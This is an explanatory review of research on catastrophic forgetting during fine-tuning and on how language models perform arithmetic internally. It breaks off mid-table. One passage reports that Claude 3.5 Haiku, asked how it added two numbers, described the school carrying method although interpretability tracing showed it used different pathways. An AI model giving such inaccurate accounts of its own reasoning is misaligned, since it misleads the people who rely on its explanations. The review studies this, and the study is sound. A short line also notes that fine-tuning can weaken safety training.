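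Damage can also be concentrated in one ability. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models separately on each of seven tasks, then ran the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated tests. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least three points, 30 fell by at least three, and 41 changed by less. But 13 of the 14 models did very badly on at least one test. Abro and Tahir also found, on three separate measures, that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

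Mohsenvand's early arithmetic add-on cut instruction-following by 16.4 points but hardly changed text prediction, so a single measure can easily miss such damage. Testing a model on the same problems used to select it can also understate the damage. A later version, trained to hold conversations, scored only 1.6 points below the original model on 250 school maths problems that Mohsenvand had used to compare five candidates. On 1,069 fresh problems it scored 5.8 points lower than the original. It solved 139 that the original had missed, but got 201 wrong that the original had solved.

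### Where the damage arises

Some of the forgetting happens because the new data never contains certain tokens. A language model ends with a table of weights called output embeddings, with one row per token. The model scores each possible next token by combining its row with the internal representation of the text so far. Each training step raises the score of the correct token and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. The scores of tokens that appear regularly in the new data are therefore sometimes raised, but when an English model trains on Korean text, the scores of many English tokens are only lowered.

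These decreases are tiny, and plain gradient descent would hardly move the rows. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an algorithm that scales each update by the recent size of the gradient:

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is the recent average gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient for a weight stays at 10⁻⁷, the step is 0.91η, nearly as large as for a gradient a thousand times bigger. A small gradient that keeps the same sign therefore moves the weight about as fast as a large one.

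In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze parts of language models while training the rest on Korean. In five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51%, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the model reduced forgetting by at most 12%.

Developers can use the same explanation to estimate the risk before training. Han and colleagues measured the share of the old text made up of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For one model with 410 million weights, the share was 34% for new maths data, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. After training, the probability the model gave to the correct token in other kinds of text fell on average by about 4% for maths, 8% for code and almost half for Korean. The three runs used different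 learning rates, so token counts may not explain the whole difference.

The proposed remedy is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. The step in the example then falls from 0.91η to 0.001η. In seven models with up to 12 billion weights, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting. It removed only 6% to 15% when the new data was English instructions, whose tokens the models already used all the time. Most forgetting in ordinary English fine-tuning must therefore have other causes.

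The learning rate matters in both cases. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at several learning rates. Among versions that had reached the same loss on the new data, those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Doubling the rate roughly doubled how far one step shifted the model's internal representations but less than doubled the drop in loss, so larger steps cause more disruption for the same amount of learning.

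Very long pre-training can make forgetting worse. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues found that models with more pre-training sometimes ended up worse after fine-tuning, even though they were better before it. Rofin and colleagues trace this to the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. Smaller steps let the model settle in a region where the loss has sharper curvature, so a fine-tuning step of the same size does more damage.

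In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) emphasise a simpler explanation, that a small model can run out of capacity. Language models can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 6 million weights trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not learn Spanish without getting worse at English, whereas a model trained on only 20 tokens per weight could. The two explanations are compatible. Marek and colleagues also found that models pre-trained at a high learning rate forgot less than others with the same pre-training loss, which capacity alone does not obviously explain.

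The type of training may matter too. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two on language models and robot-control models. When both methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones, which they measured with the KL divergence:

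KL = Σ p_new(x) × log( p_new(x) / p_old(x) )

The sum runs over all possible answers x. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one, to which it gives 0.6. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the other two in proportion, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is 0.92. This is the smallest divergence that makes the model always right, and reinforcement learning tends towards such solutions because it builds on answers the model already gives. If the training examples for supervised learning all use the less likely acceptable answer, training pushes that answer's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 2.3.

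Reinforcement learning does not guarantee less forgetting, however. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting with both methods, and the 21.4% in their table comes from a maths model trained partly with reinforcement learning. Their comparison is less direct than Shenfeld and colleagues' because they did not match the models for performance on the new task. In Mohsenvand's experiments, reinforcement learning brought back a trade-off between instruction-following and school maths unless the training also penalised distance from the previous version of the model. Staying close to the original model seems to matter more than the training method.

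### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, makes it costly to change weights that matter for the old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how important the weight is. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to that weight, so it is large if a small change would alter the old answers.

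The two-weight example from the previous section shows that the penalty can keep the weights from reaching a solution to both tasks. The weights start at (1, 1), and (0, 2) would solve both. The two weights affect the old answer equally, and F is 1 for each. The new task doesn't depend on w₂, so the penalty keeps it at 1. The new task pulls w₁ towards 0 while the penalty pulls it back towards 1, and it settles at λ/(1 + λ).

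With λ = 1, the weights end at (0.5, 1). The model then outputs 1.5 instead of 2 on the old task and 0.5 instead of 0 on the new one. Changing λ reduces the error on one task only by increasing it on the other.

The penalty treats each weight separately, but the old answer depends on their sum. A penalty on the sum, (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², stays at zero as long as w₂ rises by as much as w₁ falls, and training then reaches (0, 2). In a real network, such a penalty requires a number for every pair of weights. A model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, far too many to store.

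Elastic weight consolidation still helps when few important weights conflict. In a replication, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that the method led to much less forgetting on two sets of altered handwritten digits, but slightly slower learning of new tasks. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the method promising but notes open questions about how broadly it applies.

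*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder penalty on language models, one that treats every weight as equally important. The penalty barely affected new learning and reduced the average loss on old tests by 44% in one model and 29% in another.

### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, write the objective as

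L_total = (average loss on new data) + λ × (average loss on replayed data)

Replay reaches (0, 2) in the two-weight example, where the separate penalties fail, because the old training example contains information about how the weights combine.

How much replay helps a language model depends on how much the model would otherwise forget. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, then school maths, then competition maths. Its average score on two maths tests and a general knowledge test was 52.1 without replay and 52.8 with replay at fixed intervals. The average was 54.5 when their software replayed examples often at first and less often later, favouring those the model seemed most likely to forget.

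Replay requires old data, and most companies don't publish their pre-training data. A language model can generate a substitute, because it has learned to produce text like its training data. Marek and colleagues gave a one-billion-weight version of Llama only the marker for the start of a document. Its developers had trained it as a chatbot after pre-training, but it still produced text that resembled medical papers, essays on fairy tales and Python programs.

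Marek and colleagues then taught the model Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. This almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the model still learned Verilog. Real documents from another model's training data worked equally well with the same penalty. When they instead trained the model to predict those documents in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay, possibly because the documents were new to it.

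Replay adds computation to each step, but it also makes higher learning rates safe, and in a small-scale test the training finished sooner overall. Replay does not increase a model's capacity, so the model that could not hold both English and Spanish still got worse at one as it got better at the other. Replaying generated text may also protect rare abilities poorly, since a model seldom produces examples of them unprompted. Three broad tests would probably not reveal the loss of a rare ability.

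### Removable adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. Mohsenvand's arithmetic adapter has 10.2 million weights, 1.2% as many as the model it modifies. Multiplying its output by a switch g makes it removable:

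output = xW + g × (adapter's contribution)

Setting g = 0 turns the adapter off and restores the original model exactly, which Mohsenvand confirmed bit for bit on 100 conversations and 2,688 arithmetic steps. No other change to the weights offers such a complete guarantee, but it applies only while the adapter is off. The adapter has to be turned on for exact calculation, and the original model recognised only 81% of the cases that needed it. Mohsenvand therefore trained the conversational version to stay on all the time, and this version lost 5.8 points in school maths.

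A small adapter can still cause forgetting while it is on. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on narrow tasks. The table shows their effect on a maths test and two programming tests.

| Adapter's task | Maths | Programming (HumanEval) | Programming (MBPP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 39.3 | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| Answering questions that need reasoning about a passage | 33.4 | 51.8 | 58.8 |
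| Sorting contract clauses | 3.6 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| Sorting spoken commands | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Scores on most multiple-choice tests fell far less. A model that has learned to answer with a short label may have stopped writing out solutions and programs, in which case it could still have much of the ability. A user who leaves the adapter on gets the same results whether or not the ability remains.

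Studies comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning have found different results. Prashant and colleagues found that LoRA forgot somewhat less, while Marek and colleagues found that a smaller model both learned less and forgot more with LoRA. Forgetting also depends on which weights LoRA leaves fixed. It normally keeps the output embeddings fixed, and when Han and colleagues allowed them to change, forgetting rose 16-fold in one model and 23-fold in another.

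### Adjusted learning rates

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but slows new learning. Prashant and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the forgetting caused by one small step is at most roughly proportional to η√L, where L is the current loss on the new data. The risk is therefore greatest at the start, when the new material is least familiar. Their method, FINCH, keeps this product constant:

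η = κ / √L

κ is a constant that the developer chooses. When the loss is 4, the learning rate is half what it would be at a loss of 1. Once the loss has dropped to 0.25, the rate is twice as high, up to a fixed maximum.

Researchers taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and measured the average change in the models' scores on four older tests, which covered common sense, general knowledge and instruction-following.

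| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, old tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, old tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

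Across these and four other experiments, FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% on average. It needs no old data and almost no extra computation, so it is probably the easiest remedy to try first. Some losses don't show in the averages. Llama-3-8B still dropped 4.2 points on one test of common sense and gained 2.2 on another. The proof sets an upper limit on the damage per step but doesn't show that this schedule is the best one.

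No learning rate would keep the two-weight model from forgetting, because training on the new example alone always leads to (0, 1). A large network has many sets of weights that solve the new task, so the learning rate can affect which one it reaches.

### Repair after training

Some methods try to reverse forgetting after fine-tuning. The simplest method averages the original weights with the fine-tuned ones. In the two-weight example, averaging (1, 1) and (0, 1) equally gives (0.5, 1), which gets both tasks half wrong, just as the separate penalties did.

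Tests of weight averaging on real models have had conflicting results. Abro and Tahir found that it repaired 76% of the damage, while Prashant and colleagues found that it made the losses considerably worse. Harmon and colleagues also had poor results, including a merged model that repeated words endlessly. They suggest that the two sets of weights were too far apart.

Abro and Tahir's method, DG-Hard, tries to separate useful weight changes from accidental ones. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and breaks each matrix of differences into a sum of simple patterns of varying strength. Random changes produce many weak patterns, so the method keeps only patterns at least 2.86 times as strong as the median (for a square matrix).

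This repaired 80.9% of the damage and kept 97.3% of the performance on the new task. It also kept 73.1% of fine-tuning's unintended improvements elsewhere, compared with 56% for averaging. But six of the 41 scores that fine-tuning had left unchanged fell at least three points below the original. The method takes minutes on one graphics processor and needs no data, though Abro and Tahir tested it only on models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

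Tang and colleagues leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and attach a small corrective network, which increases the number of weights by about 0.13% and runs at every step. A switch strengthens the correction for general questions and weakens it for the specialised task. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the specialised performance.

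The 93.4% partly reflects new learning, because the corrective network learned from labelled examples of general tasks. Some repaired models did better than the original on multiple-choice tests, and these gains offset losses that the repair had not reversed. The model that sorted spoken commands recovered from 0 to only 23.2 on the second programming test, where the original scored 63.8.

Repair has worked least well on the output embeddings. Han and colleagues edited the drifted rows after training and recovered less than 5% of the loss, so this damage has to be prevented during training.

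### Keeping new facts outside the weights

The last option is to store new facts in a database instead of training the model on them. Software then finds the relevant facts and adds them to the text the model reads. The weights stay the same, so nothing in them is forgotten, and a wrong fact in the database is easy to correct or delete. Harmon and colleagues suggest this kind of retrieval as one way to rely less on knowledge in the weights.

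Retrieval generalises less well than changing the weights. A two-weight model with a stored note that (1, 0) should give 0 would answer both tasks correctly. But for the input (2, 0), which the note doesn't cover, the unchanged weights (1, 1) would give 2, while the weights (0, 2) would give 0 because they encode a rule rather than a single fact. A language model can apply a note more flexibly than this, but it still has to find the right note and use computation to read it each time. Irrelevant notes can also change its answers, as the experiments with added text showed. Retrieval therefore suits changing facts, such as prices or the names of officials, better than new skills.

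### Learning after deployment

Developers generally keep a deployed model's weights fixed between releases. A model that learned continually from its users would need many rounds of training, often on data no one had selected for that purpose. None of the experiments described here trained a commercial model this way while it was in use.

Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is. Harmon and colleagues found far less of it in widely used training methods than many earlier studies had reported, and they argue that training in stages does not automatically erode knowledge. Marek and colleagues argue that forgetting is avoidable if the model has spare capacity and the training includes something that preserves old behaviour. Both arguments are persuasive when training has a few well-planned stages. But in most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues taught a single new task to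 models with fewer than 50 million weights.

Replay gives more mixed results on longer sequences of tasks. Lu and colleagues trained models on 11 tasks in a row. In one model, fixed replay raised the final score in school maths from 52.0% to 63.8%, but two other scores fell by about a point. With self-generated replay, errors could also build up over many rounds, because each version of the model learns from text that the previous version produced. Marek and colleagues' longest test of this method showed no such problem, but it had only four simple tasks, such as sorting digits.

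Preventing forgetting leaves two other limits in place. A model that keeps everything will eventually run out of capacity. At 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 2 to 4 gigabytes of information. A network can also lose its ability to learn, as Dohare and colleagues' image classifiers did.

Mohsenvand's conversational adapter, a single update from October 2026, missed the school maths target that Mohsenvand had set in advance, even though it combined several of these remedies, including training on the model's own answers and a penalty for moving away from an earlier version. Much smaller losses would add up in a model that is updated often. If each update destroyed 1% of what remained of an old ability and nothing restored it, about 37% would be left after 100 updates.

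## How does a language model do arithmetic?

Researchers have looked inside several language models and found that, when the models answer a sum without writing out steps, they estimate the size of the answer, work out its last digit separately, and combine the two. Language models do not appear to use the school method of adding columns from right to left. Their method works well for small numbers but is less reliable for long sums, where a carry can pass through many columns, and for long multiplications, where a single digit can depend on ten or more smaller products.

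### Tokens and carries

A model receives a number as one or more tokens, and models differ in how they split it. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), Llama 3.1 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The network therefore receives 347 as one unit and has to learn from examples that the number contains a 3, a 4 and a 7. Gemma 2 splits every number into single digits, so the network receives each digit separately but has to combine them to determine the number's size.

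Grouping digits in threes can also misalign the columns. GPT-5 groups digits from the left, so in 9876 + 5432 = 15308, it splits 9876 into 987 and 6, 5432 into 543 and 2, and 15308 into 153 and 08. Adding the first tokens of 9876 and 5432 gives 1530, so the network has to move the final 0 into the answer's second token. If the length of every number is a multiple of three, the groups match those marked by commas, as in 123,456, which may be why GPT-5 did better on numbers of those lengths.

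The order of writing causes a separate problem. A model writes the leftmost digit first, but carries move from right to left:

44444 + 55555 = 99999

44445 + 55555 = 100000

Changing one final digit from 4 to 5 changes the whole answer, including its first digit, when 12345 + 87654 = 99999 becomes 12345 + 87655 = 100000. In both sums, each of the four left-hand columns adds up to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one. To write the first digit correctly, the network has to work out every carry before it writes anything. A person adding on paper avoids this by working from right to left.

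A model can't memorise all the answers either. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, count 10 billion different sums of two five-digit numbers. Developers can remove the conflict between writing digits left to right and carrying right to left by training a model to write answers backwards, as Qiu and colleagues did for some multiplications. Their model learned to write 57257 × 2 as 415411, which is 114514 reversed. General-purpose models, however, learn mostly from text with numbers written in the usual order.

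### Adding two small numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined how three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Inside each network, a number has a position on a line, which represents its size, and a position on each of several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a lies at an angle of

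360° × a / T

On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 36 and 96 all lie at the same point, so the circle represents the last digit. The other important circles have periods of 2, 5 and 100. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, much as moving a clock's hand forward adds hours. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period of circle | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
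| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

If the model used only the last circle, a small inaccuracy would give the wrong answer, because neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and 180° apart on the circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the circles protect the calculation against such inaccuracies. They tried adding numbers using only the best straight line through GPT-J's representations. Although the line fitted almost perfectly, it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right.

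To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced its internal representation with that of the original number. This made the original answer more likely. A version rebuilt from just the line and the four circles had about 86% as much effect. Removing the line and circles did roughly as much damage as removing the whole representation.

GPT-J calculates the sum in stages across its 28 layers. Attention, the part of the network that copies information from one token to another, brings both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact operation that combines the angles, but they suspect that it resembles the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

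Most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low (45.7%) or 10 too high (27.9%). These errors were no more closely associated with sums that needed a carry than other errors were, which suggests that forgotten carries don't explain the low answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the final stage, where the network strongly supports every number with the right last digit. When the correct answer is 95, for example, it also strongly supports 85 and 105.

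Llama also uses circles for hours of the day. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study, asked it for the time four hours after 18:00. Neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 responded as they would for 18 + 4 = 22, even though hours repeat every 12 or 24.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No neuron determines the answer alone. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer.

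Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into recognisable types, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. A partial drop is what one would expect if several rules contribute to each answer.

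When the model got a problem wrong, its neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it got a problem right, even though at least as many rules applied. Adding more rules would therefore not necessarily fix the errors.

The third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), traces how the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

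The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the tracing showed that the model had used the same two pathways here too. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do them separately. The explanation describes a valid way to add the numbers, so a reader could not tell from it that the network had used a different method.

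The network also uses its last-digit pathway outside ordinary sums. The features that respond to 6 and 9 are active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with the ones for 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998. This is good evidence that the features perform addition rather than store particular sums.

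The researchers studied the model through an easier-to-read substitute that reproduces the original imperfectly, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition example is one of the successes.

### How far do these accounts agree?

All three groups found parts of the network that respond to the size of the numbers and others that respond to repeating properties, such as the last digit. The pathway that computes that the answer ends in 5 does the same job as the circle with period 10, and the pathway for rough size could rely on the line or the larger circle. None of the groups found a step that carries a digit from one column to the next.

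Researchers disagree about whether this is a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues argue that circles are only part of a more varied mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise for the Claude example by treating the two pathways as complementary parts of one calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that a model may use several methods at once. Their account explains less of what happens in Llama 3.1 than in GPT-J, although Llama is much better at adding.

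This evidence comes from small numbers, most of which fit into a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time may work differently. A model that writes a long answer digit by digit also has to determine, before each digit, whether a carry is coming.

### Carries in long sums

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems and examined the network's internal state just before it wrote each digit. The states formed ten clusters, one for each possible digit. Within each cluster, the states separated according to the carry coming into the column, so the state for a 3 that included a carry differed from the state for a 3 that did not. When the model wrote a wrong digit, its state usually lay in a gap between clusters.

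Wen and colleagues conclude that the network estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total of the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the sixth digit from the right in 44444 + 55555, Φ is 0.99999, so the carry is 0. For the same digit in 44445 + 55555, Φ is exactly 1, so the carry is 1. An error of 0.00001 in Φ can therefore produce the wrong carry.

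Wen and colleagues model the errors by adding random noise to Φ before rounding. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the network would almost never make a mistake when Φ is 0.5, but it would wrongly carry 2.3% of the time at 0.9 and about half the time at 0.99999. The real errors followed this pattern. They were common when Φ was near a whole number and rare in between, and they usually made a digit one too high or too low. Wen and colleagues suggest that the noise comes partly from superposition, the overlap between stored features, and partly from attention spread over a long input.

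This also explains why Bie and colleagues found so many errors in columns that total 9 or 10. When a model adds two numbers, a neighbouring column that totals 9 puts Φ between 0.9 and 1.1, near the threshold. In some models, errors in these columns are roughly independent. When two random 100-digit numbers are added, about 19 columns total 9 or 10, so if each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole answer would be wrong about 17% of the time.

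Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness in a much smaller, single-layer network that they trained to add five-digit numbers. The network learned the last digit fastest, since no carry can affect it, and had the most trouble with carries that passed through several columns. Each of its attention heads, the units that select which tokens to copy from, used only three neighbouring columns, so it could not detect a carry that began further to the right.

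### Why multiplication is harder

In long multiplication, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other. Two four-digit numbers give 16 small products. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on, the products that belong in column k add up to

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, summed over all i + j = k

The running total for the column is sₖ plus the carry from the column before. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the columns are:

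| Column | Number of products | Their sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 1 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Tens | 2 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 3 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Ten-thousands | 3 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Hundred-thousands | 2 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Millions | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends on 10 of the 16 digit products. Four contribute to it directly, and another six affect it through the carry. The ten-thousands digit depends on 13. The units digit needs only one product, and a rough estimate of the answer's size is often enough to get the first digit, but neither shortcut works for the middle digits. Carries are also larger than in the addition of two numbers, where they are always 0 or 1.

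*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) trained small two-layer networks on this task. Every number in the training examples had its lowest digit first, so the conflict over writing order did not arise. The network trained in the ordinary way still got less than 1% of the answers completely right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the hundreds digit, but never the four digits in between. A network with 12 layers did no better.

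When the researchers changed one digit of the input, the middle digits of the failed network's answer did not change as they should have. The network had not learned to use all the input digits that affect them. A plausible reason is that gradient descent follows small improvements in the loss, and learning even most of the products may not provide one. In the thousands column above, leaving out only 2 × 7 changes the running total from 66 to 52 and the digit from 6 to 2.

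Bai and colleagues trained another network of the same size on examples that at first included written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48, then 360, then the running total, 408. They removed some of the steps at each stage of training until only the question and answer remained. The network then got 100% of the answers right without writing any steps. Its first layer had learned to pair digits and store information about their products at different tokens, and its second layer collected the information needed for each digit of the answer.

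They then tried to produce the same result without any written steps. They added a term to the ordinary loss that penalised two attention heads if the running total could not be read from their output:

L = L_ordinary + λ × (mean squared error of the running totals)

λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this signal, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. The original design was therefore large enough for the task, and the ordinary training signal had failed to lead it to a solution. The remedy is specific to multiplication, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Larger networks can also get further with ordinary training. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% accuracy.

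Putting a space between digits is a much simpler change that can also help. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained networks with about 5 million weights on a million four-digit multiplications, this time with the highest digit first. With spaces, the best network got 89% of the answers right, and two others trained from different random starting points got 80% and 78%. Without spaces, accuracy was 1%. The networks again learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last.

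A network predicts each token from its internal state at the previous token. Without spaces between digits, the state at each digit has to both represent that digit and help calculate the next. A space doesn't represent a digit, so the network can use the state there to calculate the next one. Satariyan and colleagues found that the states at these spaces formed a ring, and that the position on the ring corresponded to the incoming carry.

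They tested this by pairing problems whose thousands columns almost always had the same sum of products but different incoming carries. They copied the network's state at the space before the thousands digit from one problem into the other. In up to 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that the copied carry implied. Copying a single state had less effect for some other columns, because the network first assembled the carry at a neighbouring space.

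This result shows that a network can learn to carry without written steps, but not yet why spaces help. They might give the network more tokens on which to compute, or make the columns easier to line up. The researchers ran the version without spaces only once, but the difference between 1% and at least 78% is too large to dismiss as chance.

Writing out the steps does not solve the problem if one of the steps is too hard. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained a small model to write out all the products before adding them. The model got the single-digit products and the zeros right, but failed when it had to add as many as nine numbers in one step.

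### Errors that keep a digit odd or even

If a network stores several properties of a number separately, it can lose one and keep another. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found errors of this kind in small Qwen models. They gave five models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit, and did not let them write out steps.

Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote, 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. When the correct digit was 4, for example, the wrong digit was usually 0, 2, 6 or 8. Random wrong digits would match the correct digit's parity only 44.4% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share it.

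| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The effect is weaker in the other Qwen models and absent from Llama and Gemma. Splitting numbers into single digits can't explain it alone, because Gemma does that too. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may simply be too inaccurate to show a pattern. However, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits on those products still had the correct parity.

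The errors in the highest digits were different. In Qwen3.5-2B, 64% of errors in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which suggests a mistake in the carry. Wen and colleagues' noise model did not fit the products of two-digit numbers, probably because the network can make errors both when it calculates the products and when it adds them.

The circles may explain the parity errors. Odd and even numbers lie at opposite points on the circle with period 2, so only large noise would confuse them. Neighbouring digits are much closer together on the circle with period 10. A network could therefore get the exact digit wrong but its parity right. Bolton and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, but they looked only at the models' answers. Testing this explanation would require changing the parity signal inside a Qwen model and checking whether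 the wrong digits change with it.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the correct ones by an average of only 1.1%, so a rough estimate of the product would often not reveal the errors.

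## How accurate is AI calculation now, and what makes it exact?

In an October 2026 test, the three strongest language models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits or on products of numbers of up to 20 digits, but all three got some longer sums wrong. Running ordinary code makes the arithmetic exact, although the model can still fail to run the code or misreport the result. A network can also calculate exactly by itself if every step comes from a list short enough to check completely.

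### Two tests of long arithmetic

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published addition results for seven systems, one using GPT-4o from 2024 and the others using models from 2025. Each system was asked to add 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. The marking was lenient, accepting any reply that contained the correct sum as a separate number, but most of the systems still made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits.

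The two main mistakes are misalignment and wrong carries, and misalignment does more damage. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. A model that shifts the first number one column to the left adds 5555550 and 123456, so its answer begins with 567900. This changes almost every digit, while a wrong carry usually changes only one or a few.

| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Digits per token |
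| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
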